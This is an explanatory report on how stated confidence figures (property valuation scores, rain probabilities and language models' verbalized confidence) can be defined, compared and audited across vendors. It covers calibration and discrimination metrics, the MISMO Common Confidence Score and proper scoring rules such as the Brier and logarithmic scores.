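# Making AI Systems' Stated Confidence Comparable and Auditable Across Vendors

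## What a stated confidence means and why two vendors' numbers can differ

A stated confidence is any number, grade or range that a system reports about how likely its own output is to be right. A lender sees a score beside a computed house price, a weather app shows a percentage beside a cloud symbol, and a language model will state, on request, that it is 90% sure of its answer. People act on these figures. For example, a lender may accept a high-scoring valuation but send a low-scoring one to a human appraiser. Yet two vendors can report different numbers for the same case without either making a mistake, and they can also mean different things by the same number.

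### A house, a shower and an exam question

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data, without an appraiser's visit. Vendors sell these estimates to lenders with a confidence score, and for a long time each vendor scored in its own way. Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026), a column for mortgage professionals, gives the examples of one vendor returning "92", another "B" and another "High". In April 2026 MISMO (2026), the standards organisation of the US real estate finance industry, announced that six vendors had implemented a Common Confidence Score, which gives the probability that an estimate lies within 10% of market value.

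The percentage in a weather forecast is usually a probability of precipitation. The US National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines it as the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the same amount of melted snow, falls at any given point within a set period of one to twelve hours. So a 20% chance does not mean that a fifth of the county will get wet, or that it will rain for a fifth of the day. Such a forecast is easy to check with a rain gauge at the end of the period.

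A language model produces its confidence as text, just as it produces its answer. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, prompting them for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and 25 means a blind guess among the four options. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, also prompts models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The wording of the prompt can change the confidence a model states, and there is no common standard yet for what "90% sure" refers to.

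### What a bare number leaves out

The figure "80%" alone does not specify the event it refers to, the reference outcome that will settle whether the event happened, the population of cases in which it happens 80% of the time, or the scale (whether the number is a probability or a score out of 100). A difference in any of these is enough to make two honest vendors report different figures.

The event is the exact statement whose probability the number reports. The meteorologist Tom Frame points out that nobody can calculate a probability of rain before deciding what the event is: any precipitation or only rain, at which place, and within which interval. National services have decided differently. The American threshold is 0.01 inch, or about 0.25 mm. According to the Met Office's *What does this forecast mean?*, the British hourly forecast shows the chance of at least 0.1 mm within one hour,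 and the three-hourly forecast shows the chance of at least 0.3 mm within three. One app might therefore show 20% for the hour after noon while another shows 60% for the twelve hours after noon, and both could be excellent forecasts for the same town. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Right as rain* (2026) explains that Australia's daily forecast fixes the chances at 75% and 25% and varies the amounts. For example, it might give Port Augusta a 75% chance of at least 7 mm and a 25% chance of at least 25 mm.

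Confidence scores for property valuations can be vaguer about which event they refer to. MLS Now's support page *Realist Automated Value Model (AVM)* describes the confidence score as the likelihood that the underlying data "are reliable and useful", but also interprets a score of 80 as an 80% probability that the value lies within 18% of the estimate. These are different events, because good data can still produce a poor estimate for an unusual house.

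The reference outcome is the observation that decides whether the event happened. For rain it is a gauge reading, and the instrument can affect how the event is defined. The Australian threshold for measurable rain, 0.2 mm, follows from the gauge that the Bureau uses. Market value is harder to check because nobody observes it directly. If an AVM estimates a house at $300,000, an appraiser values it at $325,000, and it then sells for $335,000, the estimate is within 10% of the appraisal but not of the sale price. A vendor that checks against appraisals would therefore count a hit, while one that checks against sale prices would count a miss. If appraisals are generally closer to AVM estimates than sale prices are, the vendor that uses appraisals will honestly report higher confidence for the same houses.

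With language models, the reference outcome is usually an answer key, and answer keys contain errors. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check and repair *Humanity's Last Exam*. On the items where they corrected the question or the answer, the measured calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28 on a scale where 0 is perfect, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Part of the change came from clearer questions, which the model could answer better. But where only the key was wrong, confident correct answers had been scored as confident mistakes.

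The population is the set of cases over which the number is supposed to hold. Suppose two vendors estimate the price of a farmhouse on forty acres. One groups it with all three-bedroom houses in the state that have complete records, and finds that its estimates for such houses fall within 10% of the sale price 80% of the time. The other groups it with rural properties on large plots, where its estimates are that close 55% of the time. Both frequencies are correct, and the farmhouse belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with a life insurer's client, whose chance of dying within a year depends on whether the insurer conditions on age and blood pressure alone or adds weight, job and vaccination history. Conditioning on everything doesn't solve this, because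 the group shrinks to one person and there is no frequency to measure.

There are two sensible responses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the problem is real. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, so a user should choose a method that promises calibration on the set that matters to them. A lender with a rural loan book should want the 55%. Roth and colleagues go further and prove that two parties with the same data need not keep disagreeing. If two models disagree substantially on many cases, those cases contain a large group for which the models also predict different averages. Measuring the actual average in that group must show that at least one model is wrong there. The parties correct that model and repeat the process until the two models agree almost everywhere. The procedure does not guarantee that the agreed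 predictions are correct, and the models may still disagree on a few individual cases.

The scale is the rule that turns a degree of confidence into a printed symbol. RPR's *What are RVM® and AVM estimated values?*, from a property-data service for US estate agents, gives a valuation five stars when the sale price is likely to fall within 10% of it 90% of the time. Four stars means within 15% at the same 90% rate, and the range widens to 30% for one star. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a four-star valuation has roughly a 73% chance of landing within 10%. A vendor equally confident in the same estimate would report 73% on the Common Confidence Score. On the scale that MLS Now describes, which runs from 60 to 100, 60 is the worst score.

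### Ten houses, two vendors

Settling all of this defines what a number means, but its quality must be judged separately, in more than one respect. In the invented table below, two vendors agree on the price estimate for each of ten houses and differ only in the probability they give that the sale price will fall within 10% of it.

| House | Vendor A | Vendor B | Sale price within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
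| 1 | 60% | 95% | yes |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | yes |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | yes |
| 4 | 60% | 95% | yes |
| 5 | 60% | 95% | no |
| 6 | 60% | 85% | yes |
| 7 | 60% | 85% | yes |
| 8 | 60% | 85% | no |
| 9 | 60% | 40% | no |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | no |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases given 80% should come true. Meteorologists call it reliability. Vendor A is perfectly calibrated, since it said 60% ten times and six of those estimates came true. Vendor B is miscalibrated, since its 95% estimates came true four times in five, its 85% estimates two times in three, and its 40% estimates never.

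A reliability diagram shows this by plotting observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis, with perfect calibration on the diagonal. Vendor A has a single point, on the diagonal at 60%. Vendor B has three points, with observed frequencies of 80%, 67% and 0% for stated probabilities of 95%, 85% and 40%. All three are below the diagonal, which means the stated probabilities are too high. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives a realistic example from seasonal forecasting, in which a stated 65% corresponds to an actual chance of about 55%, and notes that users can take approximate corrections from such a diagram.

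Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The analyst sorts the cases into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, and N is the total number of cases. For vendor A the result is 0. For vendor B, with one bin for each of its three values, it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.183 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.21, an average gap of 21 percentage points.

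A vendor's ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a vendor gives 50% to a batch of houses of which 70% turn out well, and 70% to an equally large batch of which 50% do. Its ECE is 0.20 if the two batches fall in separate bins, but 0 if they share one, because the errors cancel. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who use ten bins of equal width, warn that their results are sensitive to that choice. Language models complicate binning further because they repeatedly give the same few round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers available, which leaves many bins sparse or empty.

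Vendor A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence numbers are useless to a lender who can pay to have only two of the ten houses appraised and must choose which two. Vendor B picks out houses 9 and 10, both of which are misses. Vendor B has discrimination, which vendor A lacks. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates cases that turn out right from those that turn out wrong.

The usual measure of it is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes as the probability that a correct case receives a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. The table has six hits and four misses, so there are 24 ways to pair a hit with a miss. Vendor B gave the hit the higher number in 16 pairs, the same number in six and the lower number in two. Ties count half, so B's AUROC is (16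 + 3) / 24, or about 0.79. Every pair is a tie for vendor A, so its AUROC is 12 / 24 = 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. If B halved all its numbers, its AUROC would still be 0.79. For this reason, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, cautions in its guide to forecast verification that the measure "says nothing about reliability".

Sharpness is how far forecasts depart from the long-run frequency, which is 60% here. Vendor A always forecasts 60%, while Vendor B's forecasts differ from it by 29 points on average. Once the long-run frequency is known, sharpness can be measured without looking at outcomes, so a vendor can be sharp and wrong, as B partly is. A lack of sharpness is still a warning, because forecasts that cluster around the long-run frequency add little, in the Met Office's judgement, to what a planner could learn from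 past records alone.

Vendor A is an extreme example, but it exposes a real weakness in ECE. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same construction, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, to explain why it also reports AUROC. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder case in real data. It compared three ways of getting a confidence from a language model, and their ECEs were too close to tell apart, at 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043. Yet a signal based on behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of the verbalized one. Resolution is closely related to discrimination and measures how much outcomes differ between cases with different stated confidence. The factor of two is rough because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions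 for each signal.

All these measures also depend on the mix of cases they are computed on. In the *ConfidenceBench* results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. A single average over such different cases doesn't describe how the model does on any one kind, so CAWCR advises splitting unlike cases into groups, provided that each group stays large enough to give reliable results.

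### Comparable is not the same as auditable

Stated confidence is comparable across vendors when the same number means the same chance of being correct. It is auditable when an outsider can check whether this is true. The two are easy to confuse because a published definition that every vendor adopts seems to provide both.

Dai and Wang give an example of confidence numbers that an outsider can audit but that are not comparable across models. They put the same questions to all six models, with the same prompt, the same scale from 0 to 100 and the same answer keys. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported 100, while GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it reported 95. A user who trusted the higher number would have relied on the less accurate answers, at least on these questions, even though the event, reference outcome, population and scale were the same for both models.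 The discrepancy could be found because the answers and keys were available to inspect.

The opposite can happen with house prices. Two vendors may both report the Common Confidence Score and compute it correctly, so that an 85% from either means the same chance. A lender that sees only the scores, and never matches them with later sales, cannot tell this pair from one in which a vendor exaggerates. The Appraisal Institute's *MISMO's AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026), a newsletter from the American appraisers' professional body, states that the common score standardizes how vendors communicate confidence but does not change each model's data, mathematics or accuracy. Veros, one of the six vendors, made much the same point when it announced its version of the score, and advised its customers to test that a vendor's output meets the definition before relying on it.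 Their agreement carries some weight because appraisers have an interest in doubting AVMs, while Veros has an interest in selling them.

An audit requires confidence ratings that the vendor issued before the outcome was known, a written definition of the event, and outcomes for all the cases or a fair sample of them. The vendor does not have to use the same scale as other vendors. An outsider could audit a vendor that reports only "High", "Medium" and "Low" by counting how often the event happened at each grade.

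It also needs many cases. One house that sells far from an estimate marked 80% doesn't show that the 80% was wrong, because the vendor allowed for one such miss in five. Ten houses are still too few. A vendor whose true hit rate is 60% will get exactly six hits in ten only about a quarter of the time, so vendor A's perfect score in the table could easily be luck. With a thousand houses at 80%, chance alone would seldom move the observed share by more than two and a half points, so a result of 70% would be strong evidence against the stated 80%. This calculation assumes that the sales are independent. They aren't when prices drop across the whole market at once, and a thousand sales from one bad quarter can provide much less evidence than a thousand independent sales.

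## Confidence scores in automated property valuation

Before the Common Confidence Score, the usual technical measure of an AVM's uncertainty was the forecast standard deviation (FSD), an estimate of the spread of the model's percentage error for a particular house. If an AVM values a house at $400,000 with an FSD of 10%, the sale price should fall between $360,000 and $440,000 about 68% of the time. Most vendors' own scores are FSDs in another form, so a score's meaning depends on how the vendor estimated and presented the FSD.

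### Estimating the error before a sale

The most direct way to predict a model's error on a house is to measure its past errors on similar houses. Cagan (2006) describes how to do this in *Method and apparatus for constructing a forecast standard deviation*, a patent application for the property-data company First American. The vendor gathers all the home sales in a large area over three or six months. It runs its AVM on each house with that house's sale hidden, and records the percentage error against the actual price. It then sorts the houses into groups with similar locations, prices and amounts of supporting data, and calculates one FSD for each group. There may be thousands of groups. A new house gets the FSD of its group, and the vendor recalculates all the FSDs every few months.

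The calculation for a group of N houses with percentage errors e is:

FSD = √( Σ e² / (N − 1) )

An ordinary standard deviation measures spread around the average error, whereas the FSD measures it around zero. A model that is always wrong in the same direction therefore has an FSD larger than its ordinary standard deviation. In Cagan's example, the errors on nine houses run from +6% to +10%, which gives an ordinary standard deviation of 1.4% and an FSD of 8.6%.

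This error-based approach needs only estimates and sale prices, so it works on neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow, and a firm can apply it to a competitor's AVM. But every house in a group gets the same FSD, and if the vendor makes the groups smaller to fix this, there are fewer sales from which to estimate each group's FSD.

A vendor can instead take a model-based approach, in which the valuation model produces a range of prices. Quantile regression, for example, estimates one price that the house has a 5% chance of selling below and another that it has a 5% chance of selling above. Together they form a 90% interval, whose width can differ for every house.

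*Uncertainty in automated valuation models* (Krause, Martin and Fix, 2020) compared error-based and model-based intervals on a large set of home sales from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The researchers, who all worked at Zillow, first used a price index to adjust every sale to the most recent month. They judged the intervals on calibration (whether a 90% interval contains 90% of the prices) and efficiency, which favours narrow intervals. Model-based intervals did better except at the very highest confidence levels. A plausible reason is that a 99% interval depends on rare, extreme errors, such as those caused by a wrong floor area in the records. A history of past errors includes such cases, but a model may be unable to anticipate them.

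The size of the difference depended on the type of model, how the researchers divided the county and how they filtered the data, so the result may not carry over to every AVM. Vendors also have to value a house today from sales made months ago, a problem that the price adjustment removed.

The two approaches can be combined. Conformal prediction starts with a model's intervals, checks them against sales the model has not seen, and widens or narrows them until they contain the promised share of prices. In *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, Bastos and Paquette (2025) tried this on homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The corrected quantile-regression intervals contained exactly the promised share, while the uncorrected ones contained too few prices. But conformal prediction guarantees that share only on average over all houses, so the intervals can still be too narrow in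 one district and too wide in another.

Other scores are based on data quality. The 60-to-100 score that MLS Now describes rates the records for a house and its comparable sales. CoreLogic, since renamed Cotality, has described its uncertainty measure as a range of estimates based on "consistency of information", and Krause and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its construction is proprietary. Good records tend to produce better estimates, but a count of nearby sales is not an error rate. In *Metrics Matter* (2005), Gordon, then director of collateral modelling at the US government-sponsored mortgage buyer Freddie Mac, called such counts an unreliable basis for a score because they don't correspond precisely to how the AVM will perform against sale prices.

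One solution is to measure how much each warning sign matters. An and Gao (2010), in *Collateral valuation confidence scoring system*, a patent that Fannie Mae filed in 2005, do this with a logistic regression:

P(error under 10%) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

Here x stands for the regression's inputs and β for their weights, which the vendor fits to past sales. The inputs include the spread of the model's past errors and the disagreement among three valuation models, which use earlier sales of the same house, tax assessments and property characteristics. They also include the estimate's distance from the neighbourhood median and the gap between predictions from the house's two most recent earlier sales, since a large gap suggests that one record is wrong.

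An and Gao predicted the probability that a valuation's error would be less than 10%, essentially the same event MISMO adopted two decades later. They found that very high and very low predicted probabilities did not match the observed rates, especially the low ones. They therefore compressed the scale and cut it off at 15% and 85%, so no house could score above 85% however good its data.

### One estimate on several scales

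Vendors have presented these error estimates in many ways. Cagan mentions letter grades from A to F alongside percentages. ICE is one of the six vendors that have implemented the common score, and its brochure *Automated Valuation Models* (2025) defines the company's own score as 100 minus the FSD. HouseCanary's *how are Confidence Scores and forecast standard deviation values related?* gives the same rule, then sorts the scores into High, Medium and Low. Freddie Mac used the same three labels with different cutoffs.

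The table sets the scales side by side. Its last column assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero.

| Scale | Printed confidence | What it refers to | Chance that the estimate is within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grades | A to F | The vendor's own ranking | Cannot be calculated |
| RPR stars | Five | 90% of prices within 10% | 90% |
| | Four | 90% of prices within 15% | 73% |
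| | One | 90% of prices within 30% | 42% |
| ICE and HouseCanary scores | 92 | FSD of 8% | 79% |
| Freddie Mac bands | High | FSD up to 13% | 56% or more |
| | Medium | FSD of 13% to 20% | 38% to 56% |
| | Low | FSD above 20% | Under 38% |
| HouseCanary bands | High | FSD under 15% | About 50% or more |
| | Medium | FSD of 15% to 30% | 26% to 50% |
| | Low | FSD above 30% | Under 26% |
| MLS Now score | 60 to 100 | Quality of the data | Cannot be calculated |

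Freddie Mac would rate an estimate with a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 14% "Medium", HouseCanary would rate it "High", and ICE would give it a score of 86. The estimate would have about a 52% chance of being within 10%.

Even those who publish FSDs and confidence scores can confuse the two. The brochure for ValueSure, an AVM that ICE promotes for its accuracy, lists FSDs of 75 to 96 and confidence scores of 25 to 4. If those FSDs were correct, ValueSure's estimates would be within 10% only about one time in ten. It is much more likely that somebody put the confidence scores in the FSD column. MLS Now appears to make the same mistake when it interprets an FSD of 82 as a range of plus or minus 18%.

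### From FSD to a probability

Under a normal distribution, the chance of an error no larger than 10% is:

P10 = 2Φ(10 / FSD) − 1

Here the FSD is in percent, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Strictly, P10 is the share of valuations in a batch that land within 10%, while the formula gives the share expected among houses with a given FSD. With an FSD of 8%, a 10% error is 1.25 standard deviations, and about 79% of a normal distribution lies within 1.25 standard deviations of its mean.

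| FSD | 100 minus FSD | P10, normal errors | P10, fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 95% | 94% |
| 8% | 92 | 79% | 83% |
| 13% | 87 | 56% | 66% |
| 20% | 80 | 38% | 51% |

The first row may explain why people read "100 minus FSD" as a probability, since the two numbers happen to agree at an FSD of 5%. They diverge quickly as FSD rises. If errors are normally distributed, an estimate with a score of 80 will miss by more than 10% about three times in five.

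The conversion is accurate only if the FSD is accurate, and Gordon explains how a lender can check this. The lender takes sales too recent to appear in public records, such as loans closed in the last 30 days, and obtains an AVM value and an FSD for each house. It then sets a range of one FSD on either side of each value, so a house with an FSD of 10% gets a range of plus or minus 10%. If the FSDs are accurate, about 68% of the sale prices should fall inside their ranges. Because each house has its own range, the lender can count houses with very different FSDs together. Gordon suggests repeating the count with ranges of plus or minus 1.28 FSDs, which should contain 80% of the prices, and 1.65 FSDs, which should contain 90%.

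In Cagan's hypothetical example, a vendor gives a group of houses an FSD of 8%, but only 55% of prices fall within one FSD. Cagan says this vendor has been too optimistic, "perhaps to increase sales", and suggests that 9% or 10% would have been more appropriate. If the errors are normally distributed, the FSD should have been about 10.6%.

For lenders who see only Freddie Mac's bands, Gordon proposes checking that at least 68% of sale prices fall within 13% of the "High" valuations. This test is lenient because the High band also contains houses with much smaller FSDs. Suppose half the houses in the band have a stated FSD of 6% and the other half 13%. If both figures are right, about 83% of the prices will fall within 13% of the valuations. If the true FSD of the houses marked 6% is also 13%, the share drops to 68% and the band still passes.

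The chance of an estimate landing within 10% also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Ulch's *AVM Testing*, a glossary from the vendor Clear Capital, reports that the company's prediction errors were not normally distributed. A common departure from the normal curve is fat tails, where most errors are small but very large ones happen more often than the curve predicts. The last column of the table shows the effect using a Laplace distribution with the same FSD but a sharper peak and fatter tails. At an FSD of 13%, the chance of landing within 10% rises from 56% to 66%, because a few very large errors inflate the FSD and most estimates are more accurate than it implies. At an FSD of 5%, the chance falls slightly, because a 10% error is then in the tail.

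A vendor might also shrink its FSDs until 68% of prices fall within one FSD of the estimate. With Laplace errors, FSDs of 8%, 13% and 20% would then correspond to chances of 76%, 59% and 44% that the price falls within 10% of the estimate, which are closer to the figures for normal errors. However, only 90% of prices would fall within two FSDs, compared with 95% for normal errors. A lender that checked only the 68% range would miss this difference.

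Bias can also make the conversion inaccurate. Suppose an AVM's values are 5% too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8% around that average. If the vendor reports an FSD of 8%, it leaves out the bias, and the FSD converts to a 79% chance of landing within 10% when the true chance is about 70%. An FSD measured from zero, as Cagan recommends, would be about 9.4% and convert to 71%, which is close to the true figure. But even an FSD measured this way can convert poorly. Cagan's nine houses have an FSD of 8.6%, which converts to 76%, yet all nine estimates are within 10%. A lender that wants to know how often an AVM lands within 10% can more safely count the estimates that do than rely on a figure converted from the FSD.

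### Twenty years of proposals for a common score

People have wanted a common measure for almost as long as AVMs have been used commercially in lending. An and Gao cite a six-page Citigroup paper by Bradley and Nuetzel, *A Standard for AVM Confidence Scores*, dated 17 October 2003. Cagan, whose application goes back to September 2004, reports that several large users had recently asked for an FSD with every valuation.

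The FSD spread, but it never became a true standard because each vendor builds its own model to produce it. Ulch warns that an FSD of 7% from one vendor can mean something quite different from 7% from another.

Some in the industry thought standardization was the wrong goal. The Collateral Assessment and Technologies Committee, an industry group, argued in *Best Practices in Automated Valuation Model (AVM) Validation* (2009) that no two AVMs work alike and that lenders should test each one frequently under different market conditions. It also said that calls for standardization generally came from people unfamiliar with AVMs. The committee was right that testing matters more than a shared label. But vendors' scores can all refer to the same event, such as an estimate falling within 10% of the price, whether the model is a neural network or a simple regression. Unless they do, a lender has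 to work out a separate translation for each vendor before it can compare their scores.

While US regulators were drafting a quality-control rule for AVMs, Kennedy (2023), head of the testing firm AVMetrics, sent them a letter proposing a "Universal Confidence Score". Kennedy judged that the FSD was difficult for everyone to understand and that its assumptions did not always suit the use. Among the alternatives, P10 and the mean absolute error (the average size of the error, ignoring direction) had a clear advantage. Kennedy chose P10 because more of the industry already used it and it was easy to explain. The letter also proposed that third parties could certify AVMs, for example only for valuations that scored above 70.

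Kennedy left the calculation to the vendors but outlined a simple version. A vendor takes all the sales in a ZIP code or metropolitan area over the last six months, finds the share of its estimates that fell within 10% of the sale price, and uses that share as the score. Kennedy considers 200 to 300 sales enough. With 250 sales and a true hit rate of 80%, the measured rate would typically be off by about two and a half percentage points, and occasionally by five. If the scores later prove too high, the vendor lowers them in the next version.

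The simple version gives every house in the area the same score, whether it is one of fifty identical units or a converted church. To fix this, Kennedy suggests subdividing by property type, size or number of bedrooms, as long as each group keeps enough sales. Cagan faced the same trade-off with groups for the FSD. Kennedy also points out that vendors' rates are not comparable if they are calculated on different sets of houses, even if all the vendors call them P10.

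MISMO took up the work in 2024. MBA NewsLink's *MISMO Calls for Participants to Join New Work Group* announced a group that would address the meaning of confidence scores, a testing framework and compliance with non-discrimination laws. MISMO (2025) put a draft of the Common Confidence Score out for public comment on 29 May 2025. It released the standard for use on 21 August, presenting it as preventive self-regulation ahead of future enforcement. The standard reached "Recommendation" status, the final step for a MISMO standard, on 21 April 2026. MISMO recognised six organisations for implementing it: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros. Two of the working group's three leaders came from Clear Capital and Veros, and the third came from JPMorganChase.

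The standard fixes both the event and the scale, which Chrisman Commentary gives as a percentage from 0% to 100%. MISMO's product page, *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025), states that MISMO has also standardized the calculation. Neither that page nor the press releases give a formula, a minimum number of sales or a pass mark. MISMO distributes the full text separately, to members through an online library and to others through an access link.

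MISMO's public statements about testing are also brief. In May 2025, a co-chair of the working group said that further standards on accuracy and fairness testing were in development and should come out later that year. In its August release, MISMO listed a "standardized testing framework" among the benefits of the confidence score standard itself but did not describe the framework. When MISMO announced the standard's final status in April 2026, it based that status on companies having implemented the score and reported no test of their results.

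The older scores are still in use. Veros says that MISMO designed the common score to replace the FSD, but Veros still prints its own VeroVALUE Confidence Score in the same report. ICE Mortgage Technology advertises a client webinar, *New AVM Common Confidence Score explained*, on the "key differences" between its score and MISMO's. Both scores could be correct even if a client sees 92 from one and 79 from the other for the same house.

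### Is "within 10%" the right event?

An estimate that is 12% too high and one that is 60% too high both count as misses, but they have very different consequences for a lender. Suppose an AVM values a house at $400,000 and the lender advances $320,000. If the estimate is 12% too high, the house is worth about $357,000 and still covers the loan. If it is 60% too high, the house is worth $250,000, and the lender is $70,000 short. Ulch likewise criticizes P10 for ignoring the size of the misses. The mean absolute error, which Kennedy also considered, would reflect the difference, but it is an average in percentage points, not a probability.

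The score also treats over-valuation and under-valuation alike, although a lender loses money mainly through over-valuation. Two AVMs with the same score of 70% can differ greatly in how often they over-value houses. An unbiased AVM has a 15% chance of valuing a house more than 10% too high and a 15% chance of valuing it more than 10% too low. For the AVM described above, whose values run 5% too high, those chances are 27% and 3%.

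Real errors are lopsided too. The Federal Reserve's *How Can We Measure the Value of a Home?* (2018) plots the ratio of AVM values to sale prices. The ratios peak very close to 1, with more values far above 1 than far below. Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic, since an estimate of twice the price gives a ratio of 2, which is farther from 1 than the 0.5 given by an estimate of half the price. Still, a lender would want to know about large over-valuations, and a symmetrical score cannot distinguish them from other errors. Alongside the FSD, Cagan's patent application already offered a "right-tail" confidence score, which, as its name implies, concerns only one side of the error distribution.

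Another difficulty is that the standard refers to market value, while testers observe sale prices. Francke (2024), in *One size fits all?*, quotes the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' definition of market value as the estimated amount a property should fetch between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The sale must be at arm's length after proper marketing, with both parties acting knowledgeably, prudently and without compulsion. Many real sales don't meet these conditions. For example, a seller who has to move next month may accept a low offer. HouseCanary raises the same problem in a white paper on measuring accuracy.

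The gap between sale price and market value can noticeably change a test's result. Suppose an AVM's errors against market value have a standard deviation of 8%, so that a score of 79% is correct by the standard's definition. If sale prices vary around market value with a standard deviation of 5%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the AVM's errors against sale prices will have a standard deviation of about 9.4%. Only 71% of the estimates will then be within 10% of the sale price. A tester would find the vendor overconfident by eight points, and the vendor could reply that its score referred to market value. A vendor can avoid this dispute by fitting its scores to sale prices, but the scores then describe prices and not market value.

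Whether an estimate falls within 10% also depends on the denominator. Gordon measures the error as a share of the AVM value, while Cagan measures it as a share of the sale price. If an AVM values a house at $300,000 and it sells for $332,000, the error is 10.7% by Gordon's method and 9.6% by Cagan's, so the estimate is within 10% only by Cagan's method. The common score's wording, "within 10% of market value", matches Cagan's method if the tester uses the sale price as market value.

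Finally, the score is uninformative for the most predictable houses. If errors are normally distributed, an FSD of 2% and an FSD of 3% both give a chance of more than 99.9%. A loan buyer who cares about errors of 5% cannot tell these estimates apart from the score.

Supporters of the score have good replies to some of the criticisms, mainly that it is simple. Loan officers can understand "an 85% chance of being within 10%" without knowing what a standard deviation is, and Veros argues that the FSD was often too complex for them to understand. Lenders and testers also already calculate P10, so they can compare a batch of scores with a familiar figure.

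Another advantage is that a vendor can estimate the chance of being within 10% directly from past results, as An and Gao did, whereas converting an FSD to a probability requires assuming the shape of the error distribution. Fat tails and bias therefore don't distort the score, provided that future errors resemble past ones.

These are strong reasons for having the score, but they make a weaker case for relying on it alone. A vendor that can estimate the chance of being within 10% can use the same data to estimate the chance of over-valuing a house by more than 20%, so a lender could ask for both.

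No vendor, lender or testing firm appears to have published a test of whether the scores are accurate. One reason may be that the scores are new, and a house has to sell before anyone can check its score.

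## Scoring rules for stated probabilities

In the earlier table of ten houses, vendor A is perfectly calibrated but gives every house the same 60%, while vendor B picks out the bad estimates but overstates its chances. To rank them, a tester needs a single score that reflects both calibration and the ability to pick out bad estimates. The score should also give a vendor no reason to report a probability other than the one it believes.

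A scoring rule assigns a number to each stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the rule that now bears his name. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could end up predicting something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out what would score well than what the weather would do. The usual modern form of the score is:

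Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes, rain and no rain, the score is twice as large. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42.

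On the ten houses, vendor A scores 0.24 and vendor B scores 0.20, so B scores better despite its poor calibration. Nearly half of B's total comes from the one house it marked 95% and got wrong.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't, and again lower is better. Vendor A averages 0.67 and vendor B 0.64. The main difference from the Brier score is that the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If the event doesn't happen, a stated 95% scores 3.0, 99% scores 4.6, and 100% scores infinity, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

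This can change which vendor ranks higher. Suppose vendor B had said 99% instead of 95% for its first five houses. Its Brier score would be 0.21, still better than A's, but its logarithmic score would be 0.79, worse than A's. Both scores are proper, so a vendor does best on either by being honest, but they can rank two imperfect vendors differently. A tester should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

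### Why an honest report scores best

Suppose a vendor believes that an event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The expected Brier score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The vendor's report doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. On average, exaggerating by ten percentage points worsens the score by 0.01, and exaggerating by thirty points worsens it by 0.09.

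Absolute error, |p − y|, isn't a proper scoring rule. If a vendor believes the probability is q and states p, its expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the expected error is always lowest at 0 or 1 unless the vendor believes exactly 50%, as Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. For example, a vendor who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 if it says 70% but only 0.30 if it says 100%.

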